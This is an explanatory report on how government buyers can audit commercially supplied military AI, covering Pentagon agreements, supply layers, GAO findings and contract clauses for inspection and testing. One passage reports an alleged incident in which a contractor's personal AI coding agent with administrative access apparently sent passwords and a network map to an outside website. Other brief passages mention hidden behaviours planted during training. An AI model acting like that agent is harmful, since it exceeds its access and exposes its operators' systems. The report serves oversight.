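# How to audit vendor-built military AI when the government buyer cannot see inside it

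## What a military buys when it buys AI, and what it can see

Military artificial intelligence is software that learns from data and helps an armed force with work such as sorting drone footage, summarising intelligence reports, planning supply runs or proposing targets. Armed forces once had contractors build most of their software to order, but they now buy much of their AI as commercial products. The large language model gets most of the attention. It is a network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents, and it can also operate other programs when connected to them. A military buys the model as part of a system, which also includes the surrounding software, data, permissions and people. Any company that supplies part of the system, from the model's developer to the owner of the data centre, is a vendor.

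The buyer typically sees little of what it buys. It can type a question and read the answer, and it has a contract and some documentation. The vendor usually keeps the code, the training data and the records of what its engineers did.

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". The networks are Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 holds information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7 is a semi-official term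 for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Not all of the announced agreements were final. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts while others were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave neither dates nor sums. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a ninth company since. According to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, newer vendors claimed that the military was bringing them onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from eighteen or more. If so, every check in that process has to fit into a sixth of the time or less.

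Unclassified use is even larger, with over 1.3 million people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal, in its first five months. The portal opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. All three run at Impact Level 5, the level for sensitive unclassified data.

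The eight companies on the classified list sell different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments that models run in, as well as their own models. TechSpot reported that Nvidia and Reflection are there for open models, though Reflection had not yet released one. "Deploying AI" can therefore mean supplying a data centre, a model, or a model that has not been released, and an auditor first has to work out which of these the military is buying.

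### One purchase, layer by layer

Suppose a military buys a command-and-control tool, the software a headquarters uses to follow a battle and send orders, with a language model behind a chat window. A staff officer asks which bridges within thirty kilometres can carry tanks tonight. The application, which is the part with the screen, adds standing instructions that the officer never sees and requests relevant records from the data platform. The data platform combines sensor feeds, logistics databases and intelligence reports, and controls which records each user may read. It returns two engineering surveys and last week's imagery. The application sends the question, instructions and records to the model as one long text. The model produces an answer, which a filter may block or trim before it reaches the screen. All of this runs on a cloud host's computers. The officer also depends on each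 vendor's updates and on the engineers who keep the tool working, none of which appear on the screen.

Suppose the answer names a bridge that collapsed on Tuesday. The fault might lie in a stale survey, in a permission that hid the newer one, in a clumsy standing instruction or in the model itself, and the officer cannot tell which from the answer alone. Whether the buyer can tell depends on what it sees of each layer. Before anyone negotiates for more, the position is roughly this:

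| Layer | Who usually runs it | What the buyer sees by default | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | A commercial cloud company, in a facility the government has approved | Its own accounts, settings and usage records | The hardware, the host's administrator accounts and the records of their use |
| Data platform | A platform company or integrator | The data it put in, and a screen for setting permissions | The source code, the mechanism that enforces permissions, often the full audit log |
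| Applications | The platform company or a smaller software firm | Screens and outputs | The source code, standing instructions and filters |
| Model | The developer, or a host on its behalf | Inputs, outputs, a version name and whatever documentation the developer releases | The weights, the training data and most internal test results |
| Updates | Each vendor, for its own layer | Release notes, sometimes | The full list of changes and the process that produced them |
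| Support staff | The vendors and their subcontractors | The names and clearances of people with government accounts | What those people do with the vendor's own tools |

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Whoever holds them can run, inspect or alter the model. An audit log is a tamper-protected record of who did what in a system and when. Without the log, a buyer can set permissions but may not know whether the platform enforces them. Army officials raised this concern in a 2025 memo about a prototype battlefield network.

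The application layer, which is easy to underrate, can include controls that a seller has added on top of someone else's model. White House guidance on language models lists standing instructions, filters and further training among them. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for requesting such information, with the caveat that the amount available "will vary depending on the contractor's role within the software supply chain". That wording comes third-hand, from DefenseScoop's reporting as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. But the point is hard to dispute, because a reseller cannot hand over information the developer never gave it.

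Buyers can also learn less from a model's brand name than they tend to assume. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between the developer Anthropic and the Pentagon, recounts how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals from Anthropic's Claude in 2025. The agency was using the general commercial model, while national security users had a separate one, Claude Gov, with different limits. A buyer would have needed to know which of the two was tested before relying on a test result for "Claude."

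Support staff get the least scrutiny of the six and can have the widest access. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military under the company's classified agreement. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed deals worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, reports that all four deals contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data.

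Subcontractors add still more people with access. WIRED alleged in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon environment, where the contractor's credentials gave it administrative access for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. After an independent investigation, Accenture called the allegations meritless but did not clarify whether it denies that the agent was connected, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The incident remains unproven, but a contractor's account is an ordinary way to get around every control on the model.

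The Pentagon has not settled its own rules here either. In a memorandum of 27 October 2026, nearly six months after the eight agreements, it commissioned a study of how vendors should obtain authorisation, accounts and access to customer data on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

### How the form of supply changes the picture

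A military can get the same model in several ways, and what the buyer and the vendor can each see depends on which one it uses.

With an online service, the vendor or its cloud partner runs the model and the buyer logs in. GenAI.mil and OpenAI's deployment on classified networks both work this way. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and monitoring programs around the model. OpenAI runs and updates these itself, and expects to use them to verify independently that the Pentagon stays within agreed limits. That presumably requires seeing some of what users send, though the company does not explain how much. Control of the safety stack also lets the vendor change what the system refuses at any time without changing the model. The buyer can send inputs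 and read outputs, which is called black-box access.

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of a model installed on a classified network. The Pentagon used it from March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which binds only as a contract. A monitoring program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot intervene. An auditor would want to know whether anyone in the government reads them, and who. Anthropic's lack of access does not mean that the Pentagon has it, because a partner's platform sits between them.

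Two courts reviewed this arrangement and ruled in opposite ways. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that can shut a company out of defence contracts, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The California court struck down one such designation in August 2026, partly because the government had backed away from its claim of a vendor back door into the deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under another statute. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, that court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights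 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

Both courts have a point about the engineering, however the legal dispute ends. Once such a model is installed, its developer influences it through the original weights and each new delivery, so auditors should concentrate on checking these. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic itself argues that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deployment.

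Open weights give the buyer more access. The developer publishes the weights, and the buyer downloads them and runs the model on computers it controls. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which is supplying the Pentagon with open models, argues that this openness improves security. Roslyn Layton, in a commentary for Federal News Network, argues that inspectable models let the government test for bias and enforce rules of engagement. The buyer can freeze a version and test it for as long as it likes, and no vendor can switch it off. It also has white-box access, so it can examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. But the weights of a large model are billions of numbers that can't be read like code, and developers often withhold the training data. A buyer with all the weights may still not know whether someone planted a hidden behaviour during training.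 The buyer also has to do its own maintenance.

When the AI is a sealed unit in a vehicle, such as a drone's navigation module, the military owns the hardware and controls physical access to it, but the vendor may have encrypted the storage and reserved the diagnostic port for its own technicians. If the unit has no network link, nobody can alter or monitor it remotely, so its logs have to be collected during maintenance, possibly with a tool that only the vendor has. OpenAI's agreement excludes this kind of installation on the grounds that it could enable autonomous lethal weapons.

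A military often uses several of these forms at once, sometimes with the same model. An audit of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil therefore applies only partly to ChatGPT inside a classified targeting tool.

### What an audit is

An audit is an examination of a system by people who neither built it nor depend on its being approved. They judge the system against criteria set beforehand, using evidence they collect or verify themselves, and write findings that someone with power over the system has to answer. Three other procedures can be mistaken for an audit.

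Acceptance testing checks whether the vendor delivered what the contract specifies, so that the buyer can take delivery and pay. A system can pass even if it contains a function the contract doesn't mention. A financial audit checks payments, and a vendor whose invoices are accurate may still have delivered a flawed model.

Security authorisation causes the most confusion because it involves a lot of real inspection. It ends in an authorisation to operate, in which a responsible official formally accepts a system's security risk and lets it run on a government network. The official often relies on documents the vendor supplied, and the decision does not establish that the system's answers are any good. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorisation for sensitive unclassified work. Yet in April 2026 the D.C.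 Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, still had to ask the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. Auditors would have asked this before anyone used the system.

Every check on a vendor-built system contributes to answering at least one of three questions:

- Who can see, change or stop the system? This covers the vendor's staff, the cloud host's administrators, subcontractors and the buyer's own users.
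- What does the system do? Performance belongs here, and so does any undisclosed behaviour, meaning anything a model does that the buyer was never told about and that ordinary tests do not show.
- Is it still the system that the auditor checked?

Buyers neglect the last of these most easily, and recent changes to the Pentagon's Maven platform show why it matters. Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir runs for the military, used to include Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September 2026 Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok instead, and that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users liked the new ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. The platform is still called Maven, but any test report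 on it from the previous year describes a different system.

### Who does what on the American side

The programme office buys and manages the system. It knows the most about the system but also wants it in service, so its assurances need checking. Sometimes another body, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, starts the purchase. The Brennan Center for Justice describes the unit as a bridge between Silicon Valley and the military.

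The contracting officer can bind the government to a contract or change one. An auditor who wants to see a log or a test report will usually start by asking this officer which version of the contract is in force, and it may take time to find out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for custom OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, then said it was not the final text and the correct one would follow at some point. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the executed contract.

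The authorising official signs the authorisation to operate and, by withdrawing it, can stop a running system faster than anyone else. Testers in the armed services and the Pentagon's central test office carry out test and evaluation, the military's process for finding out whether a system works and is fit for use. The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, can demand records even if no contract provides for it, and reports to both Congress and the Secretary.

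Congress writes the law and the budget, and its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, has studied how agencies buy AI. Individual members have far fewer ways to get information. In a letter of 6 July 2026 to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the eight classified-network agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contract language and a description of the tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

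## Why government buyers lack insight

Government buyers lack information about their AI partly because they never secured a right to it, or because nobody on their side knew what to ask for. Senator Warren assumes in her letter that someone at the Pentagon could describe its tests if they chose to, and she may be right. The most detailed public evidence of these gaps in rights and knowledge is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an April 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

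GAO reviewed 44 contracts and agreements that four agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible for 13 AI purchases. The Pentagon made four of the purchases. Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, made the rest. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so the results do not generalise to federal buying, let alone to military buying. Much of the evidence is officials' accounts of their own difficulties, and all the contracts were signed more than a year before the classified-network agreements of May 2026.

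### Contracts that ask for too little

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages the Maven programme that GAO examined, found they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliverables. If a contract sets no accuracy requirement, a vendor whose software misses half the trucks in a drone video has not breached the contract and does not have to explain the failure. The officials are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

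The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a civilian body, lost its leverage by using an existing contract for a generative AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, but the existing one limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so the agency could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

Another civilian buyer, the General Services Administration, acquired a chatbot it had not asked for when it was buying software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment and the vendor offered the chatbot as an extra. An auditor would later have found no requirement to judge the chatbot against. Military buyers of ordinary office software face the same risk.

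The study reports that Army officials working on targeting software for the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle, received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million annually. They rejected these terms and are looking for cheaper ones. The price does not determine what the Army may inspect, but if the Army builds its vehicles around software it licenses by the year, it will probably be in a weak position to ask for more access at renewal.

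Writing better requirements takes people who understand the technology. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO that they had too little access to data scientists and software engineers. One team at Veterans Affairs struggled even to set criteria for choosing between vendors. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes a similar lack of expertise among national security officials in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book. She quotes the staff of a national commission on AI, who had met many officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission delivered its final report in 2021, and some of those officials have presumably learned a good deal since.

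Buyers often fail to write down what they learn. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial photographs had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies GAO reviewed required staff to record such lessons. GAO recommended that they do so, and all four agreed.

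The Pentagon has been slow to issue common guidance on buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance and no timetable for producing any. The Pentagon accepted the criticism, and by May 2025 it had published a general strategy and drafted a decision aid, progress that was rated "partially addressed". The armed services were mostly waiting for the Pentagon. The Navy planned to update its guidance within 90 days of a central strategy, the Air Force hoped to have its own by January 2026, and the Army had given no date. A toolkit of standard contract clauses, which a Pentagon strategy had called for in June 2022, was still unfinished in September 2025.

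In April 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, still called for a binding instruction (Courtney, 2026). Courtney writes that the Air Force has the most structured guidebook of any service, but that programme offices follow it inconsistently because it is informal. The contract templates of October 2026 fill part of the gap, at least for language models. Congress's defence act for 2026 requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027.

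### Renting from a chain of suppliers

An army can take apart a product it buys, but when it buys a service, it receives only outputs and the system stays with the vendor. Most of the contracts that GAO studied were for services. There are good reasons for this. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems said that a vendor's continuing work affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did. GAO adds that AI systems need continual assessment because they learn continuously. A language model in use typically stays fixed until the vendor replaces it, but replacement is an equally good reason to keep testing.

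The type of agreement also affects the buyer's rights. The Pentagon signed its July 2025 deals with four leading AI companies as other transaction agreements, which are generally outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. These agreements attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but they can lack clauses that an ordinary contract would include by default. Officials have to decide which protections to write in, so an auditor cannot assume that a familiar oversight clause is there. Under ordinary contracts for commercial products, the government often accepts the vendor's standard licence. Courtney notes that such a licence can restrict use to particular programmes, users or computing environments, which may leave another military service unsure whether it may use the model.

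Subcontracting weakens the buyer's position further. If the Pentagon signs with a platform company that licenses a model from a developer, and the developer rents computers from a cloud host, the contract binds only the platform company of these three companies. The platform company may not know what data went into the model, and it can give the Pentagon a right to inspect only if it obtained one from the developer. The public can learn even less, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, does not apply to contractors.

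Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Its tools include other companies' language models. Toh and Mullins argue that renting limits the military's capacity to control and oversee the models and data behind its operational decisions, and they want the government to rebuild that capacity itself.

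That article is an opinion piece, and renting need not leave a buyer quite so helpless. The General Services Administration also rents the models on USAi, its platform for federal employees, but its contract language limits how vendors can access the chats. It runs leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. The tests show when a model has got worse, though they don't reveal its training data.

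### Speed as policy

Haste caused some of the damage in both the Maven and the FEMA cases. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He told the armed forces that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He wanted the military to have vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

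Hegseth also listed authorisations to operate, test and evaluation, and contracting among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. He ordered measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but did not explicitly ask for error rates.

According to Courtney, the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software. The Army may need a separate assessment for each setting, because approval for an office network does not carry over to a disconnected device in the field. A four-month review does not fit into 30 days. Reviewers can start before the public release if the vendor gives them early access, or they can check only what changed. Otherwise they must drop part of the review or finish it after soldiers have begun using the model. If the vendor then releases a successor,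 the completed report describes software that is being replaced.

There are serious reasons to hurry. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. A slow process isn't necessarily thorough, since much of the delay comes from market research and contract approvals. One of Hegseth's orders should also help auditors, because it requires programme managers to insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. An auditor can use the same connections to attach test equipment. And the board cannot waive the security and assessment duties that Congress wrote into the defence act. But most of the practices that give a buyer insight are not in statute, and a programme manager whose superiors rank projects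 by speed has little reason to defend them.

### Why vendors hold things back

A model's weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so a company that shares them may lose its main asset. A competitor could learn nearly as much from a detailed account of how the company trained the model. Vendors are also cautious for security reasons, because every additional copy must be guarded and a full description of a safety filter helps anyone trying to get round it. Courtney cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, that attacks on AI systems currently outstrip the available defences.

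Disclosure also costs money, because vendors need staff, often with security clearances, to assemble the documents, keep them current and answer questions about them. A large developer can afford this more easily than a firm of forty people. Concerns about intellectual property already deter some companies from government work, and Courtney, who recommends stronger government rights, expects them to reduce the number of vendors.

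The vendors' case against disclosure is strongest where disclosure would add risk or cost without producing insight. A contracting officer could not learn from billions of weights why a model recommended one bridge over another. Some buyers in GAO's study, who had no trade secrets to protect, partly agree. Officials from the more established programmes said the government should put owning its data ahead of acquiring algorithms.

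That is a good argument against automatically demanding weights and source code, but these are only a small part of what an auditor needs. An auditor also needs records of who logged in last month, what changed in the latest update and which tests the model failed. These records are readable, and a competent vendor should already have them. The risk of theft depends heavily on where the inspection takes place and who carries it out, so it is usually a reason to control those conditions rather than refuse the inspection.

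A vendor is also poorly placed to decide which disclosures would be useful, because the audit is partly a check on the vendor's account. Deeks warns that companies could be "careless or untruthful about the training data they use" or might misrepresent how reliable their systems are, according to *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of her book. An honest vendor can be wrong about its product too, particularly when a customer uses it for something the vendor never tried.

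### The double black box

Even a contract that gave the buyer everything the developer has would leave some of a model's behavior unexplained. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights until its outputs improve, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. The developer can read every weight and still be unable to say which considerations led to a particular answer. Testing is also difficult. Officials at the standards institute told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist because the services are so varied and complex.

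In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes national security decision-making as already a black box. Classification hides it, Congress has few expert staff, and courts largely defer to the executive. Outsiders who do gain access depend on someone who can explain what the government did and why. If officials relied on an AI system they cannot interpret, that person may have no explanation to give, because even insiders cannot fully see the reasons for the decision.

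A government lawyer may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, and so cannot tell whether someone obtained it unlawfully. After a mistaken strike, blame could fall on the commander, the programme office, the platform company or the developer. Secrecy already makes it hard to identify the responsible agency, and Deeks calls the combination of these two problems "double unaccountability".

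GAO's study partly tests Deeks's argument, because its auditors got inside the first box. They chose their four Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They found vague requirements, scarce experts and poor record-keeping, all of which people can fix without understanding a neural network. For an auditor with a clearance, the vendor's commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the government's. Deeks recognises that contractors make matters worse, but her metaphor has only two boxes, and it could easily lead a buyer to think the problem is more mysterious than it is.

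Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, raised a different objection at a discussion of the book. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. The question is fair, because nobody can inspect an analyst's brain either, and agencies judge analysts largely by their record. But his objection depends on the AI being accurate, and a buyer with no performance requirements and no tests of its own cannot establish that. An analyst's record is also a better guide than a model's when the buyer replaces the model within 30 days of a new release.

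Patel, who broadly accepts the argument, doubts that more reporting to Congress would solve the problem. The laws Deeks takes as models cover distinct events, such as a covert operation, whereas a command-and-control system may run all day and produce many outputs. Legislators would have to decide which outputs they wanted to hear about, and may not have staff who could interpret them. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks, in a March 2026 lecture, suggested a law requiring the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI. That would settle who is responsible, but the president would know no more than anyone else about how the model works.

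Her argument is strongest for Congress, the courts and the public. It fits the programme office less well, because the office is inside the first box and could have asked for much of what it lacks. But the boxes do make each other worse in every audit, because classification limits the number of people who may examine a system, and few of those people know much about machine learning.

### What the vendor cannot see

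On a classified network, the vendor may know as little about how its model is used as the buyer knows about how it was built. The California court accepted that Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude. In an April 2026 filing to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic also said that it could not manipulate the model once it was on such a network (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026) and that it had no "kill switch" (Axios). Anthropic was fighting the supply chain designation at the time, so it had an interest in appearing powerless.

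Close to 600 Google employees raised the same point in an open letter opposing a deal to put Gemini on classified networks. They warned, as quoted by The Next Web, that on networks cut off from the internet, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Fortune (2026) reports that Google went ahead and agreed to Gemini's use for "any lawful purpose". Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, employees called these safeguards technically unenforceable because Pentagon policy prohibits outside entities from imposing controls on its AI systems. An overseer can learn from such contract language what the parties promised, but it isn't evidence of how anyone uses the model.

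OpenAI offers its access as reassurance, arguing that its cloud-only arrangement, with its own safety stack and cleared staff, makes its limits more enforceable. Anthropic instead pointed to its lack of access. Both positions have merit, because a vendor that can see enough to catch misuse can also see things the military would rather keep private.

The vendor's inability to see how its model performs on an isolated network also harms the buyer. On a public service, a developer can notice that thousands of users are hitting the same fault and correct it. On an isolated network, an officer who catches the model misreading map coordinates may tell a colleague and carry on. The military lacks the means to find the cause, and the developer, which probably could find it, never sees the bad answers. Someone on the military side has to collect these failures, remove the classified details and send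 the developer a version it can reproduce. Otherwise, the fault may well remain in the next release.

### What contracts, staff and science can each fix

| Cause | Main remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable requirements, or no right to test after award | Contract | Agreements already in force, unless the vendor agrees to change them |
| Records that stay with the vendor of a rented service | Contract | Someone still has to read the records |
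| Subcontractors that owe the buyer nothing | Contract, with the same duties at every link | A developer with plenty of other customers can refuse |
| Trade secrets and fear of theft | Contract, with controlled inspection | Disputes over what is relevant |
| Vague questions, unrecorded lessons and unread documents | Skilled staff | Competition from private employers |
| Faults that the vendor never hears about | Skilled staff, with a contract duty on the vendor to respond | Faults that the parties cannot reproduce without secret data |
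| No accepted tests for many uses | Better science | Buyers have to write their own tests meanwhile |
| Answers that nobody can fully explain | Better science | Tests can measure reliability without explaining it |

The table omits speed and classification because the government itself controls both. Hegseth or a successor could lengthen the 30-day period, and officials could give more auditors security clearances.

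The contract remedies are the quickest to write, but they depend on staff who understand them. Maven's managers held a two-day summit on data rights with their legal, programme and contracting staff to work out what the contracts should contain. Afterwards, they told GAO they still needed training on the clauses.

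## Contract terms that give a right to inspect

Contract clauses determine most of what an auditor can later demand, which is why Maven's managers wanted training on them. The best time to obtain these clauses is before award, while several vendors still want the work. After award, a vendor can charge extra for any log or test report that the contract leaves out, or refuse to supply it. FEMA, for example, could not add a testing requirement to its existing contract.

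### What the buyer gets by default

Data rights are the government's legal rights to use, copy, inspect and share a vendor's software and technical documents. In American defence contracts, they depend mainly on whether the software is commercial and who paid to develop it.

The vendor's standard licence normally governs commercial software, and it usually lets the customer run the software but forbids reverse engineering. The exceptions are when the licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. The second exception gives a contracting officer room to negotiate, provided the government has worked out what it needs.

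The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's procurement rulebook, bases the government's rights to custom software on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights and may show the code to anyone. If it shared the cost, it usually gets government purpose rights, which let it give the code to another company for government work, including an audit. If the vendor paid for everything, the government gets restricted rights, which allow little beyond running and maintaining the software.

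Unless the contract lists source code as something the vendor must deliver, the government can hold unlimited rights in code it never receives. The vendor generally remains the owner even when the government's rights are unlimited, so Palantir's ownership of the Maven Smart System does not by itself settle what the military may inspect. The DFARS categories were designed for programs, databases and manuals, so a contract for AI should specify how it treats model weights, standing instructions and test results. It should also give the date of any clause it cites, because the FAR Council (2026), which includes the Pentagon, has proposed twelve rules to rewrite the main federal procurement regulation.

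The parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate almost all of these terms, including who may see the code, who keeps the logs, how soon the vendor must report a breach and what happens if it doesn't. With some exceptions, the law requires prototype agreements above $5 million to let GAO examine the company's records, but this doesn't give the programme office access. The freedom to negotiate lets a well-prepared buyer ask for unusual rights without fitting them into the categories of an older rulebook, but an unprepared buyer may leave out a right it needs. If a competitively awarded prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to a production contract without a new competition, and the omission may carry over into that larger contract.

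### A draft clause to borrow from

The most useful public wording for a right to inspect is in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) released in March. GSA published a heavily revised version on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. Both versions are mainly about protecting government data and keeping political bias out of AI, so the terms an auditor would want are scattered among others. Neither version was binding when GSA published it, but any buyer can copy the wording into its own contract.

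### Documents

A good contract term on documents names each document, sets a delivery date and requires the vendor to update the documents when the system changes. Without such a term, the buyer gets only what the developer publishes for everyone.

Paragraph (e)(6) of the March draft would let the government request "existing commercial documentation" on the system's decision-making logic and operating parameters, its known limitations and performance figures, and the vendor's methods of testing for bias. Because the paragraph covers only existing documents, a vendor that has never tested its model on military maps has no report to hand over, and a buyer who wants one has to order the work and pay for it. The draft also forbids the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law specifically requires it. This could shut out an auditor from a private firm, so the contract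 should name outside auditors among the permitted readers.

The simplest document is a list of the AI systems in use. The March draft requires it within 30 days of award. The June wording lets the contract set the date and, if the contract gives none, allows the vendor 120 days from starting work. That wording appears in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), line-by-line objections from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers. If the Pentagon does take new models within 30 days of release, the vendor could replace a model before the list naming it is due.

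Under the June version, the contractor also need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Most audits can be done without the weights. The trade secrets exception is more worrying, because the vendor initially decides what counts as one and could apply the label to an embarrassing test report. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to name each document it withholds, give a reason and let a cleared auditor read the document under controlled conditions.

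The industry's main complaint is that resellers depend on the developer. The June version is meant to solve this by dividing suppliers into four roles. The developer trains the model, the system operator hosts it, the system integrator configures it for a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished application. The main contractor must pass the relevant duties on to each of them. Alternatively, according to draft text quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, it can obtain a signed attestation that each has met them. The Coalition replies that large model providers neither negotiate their terms nor sign attestations for individual contracts. It wants the duty limited to information within the contractor's "possession or control", and wants the provider's published documents accepted as a substitute.

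That fairly describes a small reseller's position, but a buyer who accepts the substitute must again rely on the developer's website. The Business Software Alliance (2026) also argues that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers, but its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, so some of the developers whose cooperation it treats as unobtainable are its own members. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, raises a stronger objection, that the passed-down duties are unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

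The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also suggests that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accept. This would suit the Pentagon, which already has direct agreements with OpenAI, Google and others. It can ask for the documents once and share them with every programme that buys the same model through a reseller.

### Testing the live system

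Buyers should be able to test the system their staff actually use, since a test of the model alone will miss faults in the filters or standing instructions. Paragraph (i)(2) of the March draft meets this need by letting the government run automated tests on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", at any time and with its own benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring method). The contractor must supply the tools for running these tests.

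The government need not show the contractor the test questions. Questions the vendor has never seen, called held-out test data, are valuable because nobody can have tuned the system to them. The draft also classes the benchmarks as government data, which vendors may not use for training. But once the questions have passed through a vendor's computers, the government has to rely on the vendor to follow that rule, so it is worth keeping some questions that have never been run.

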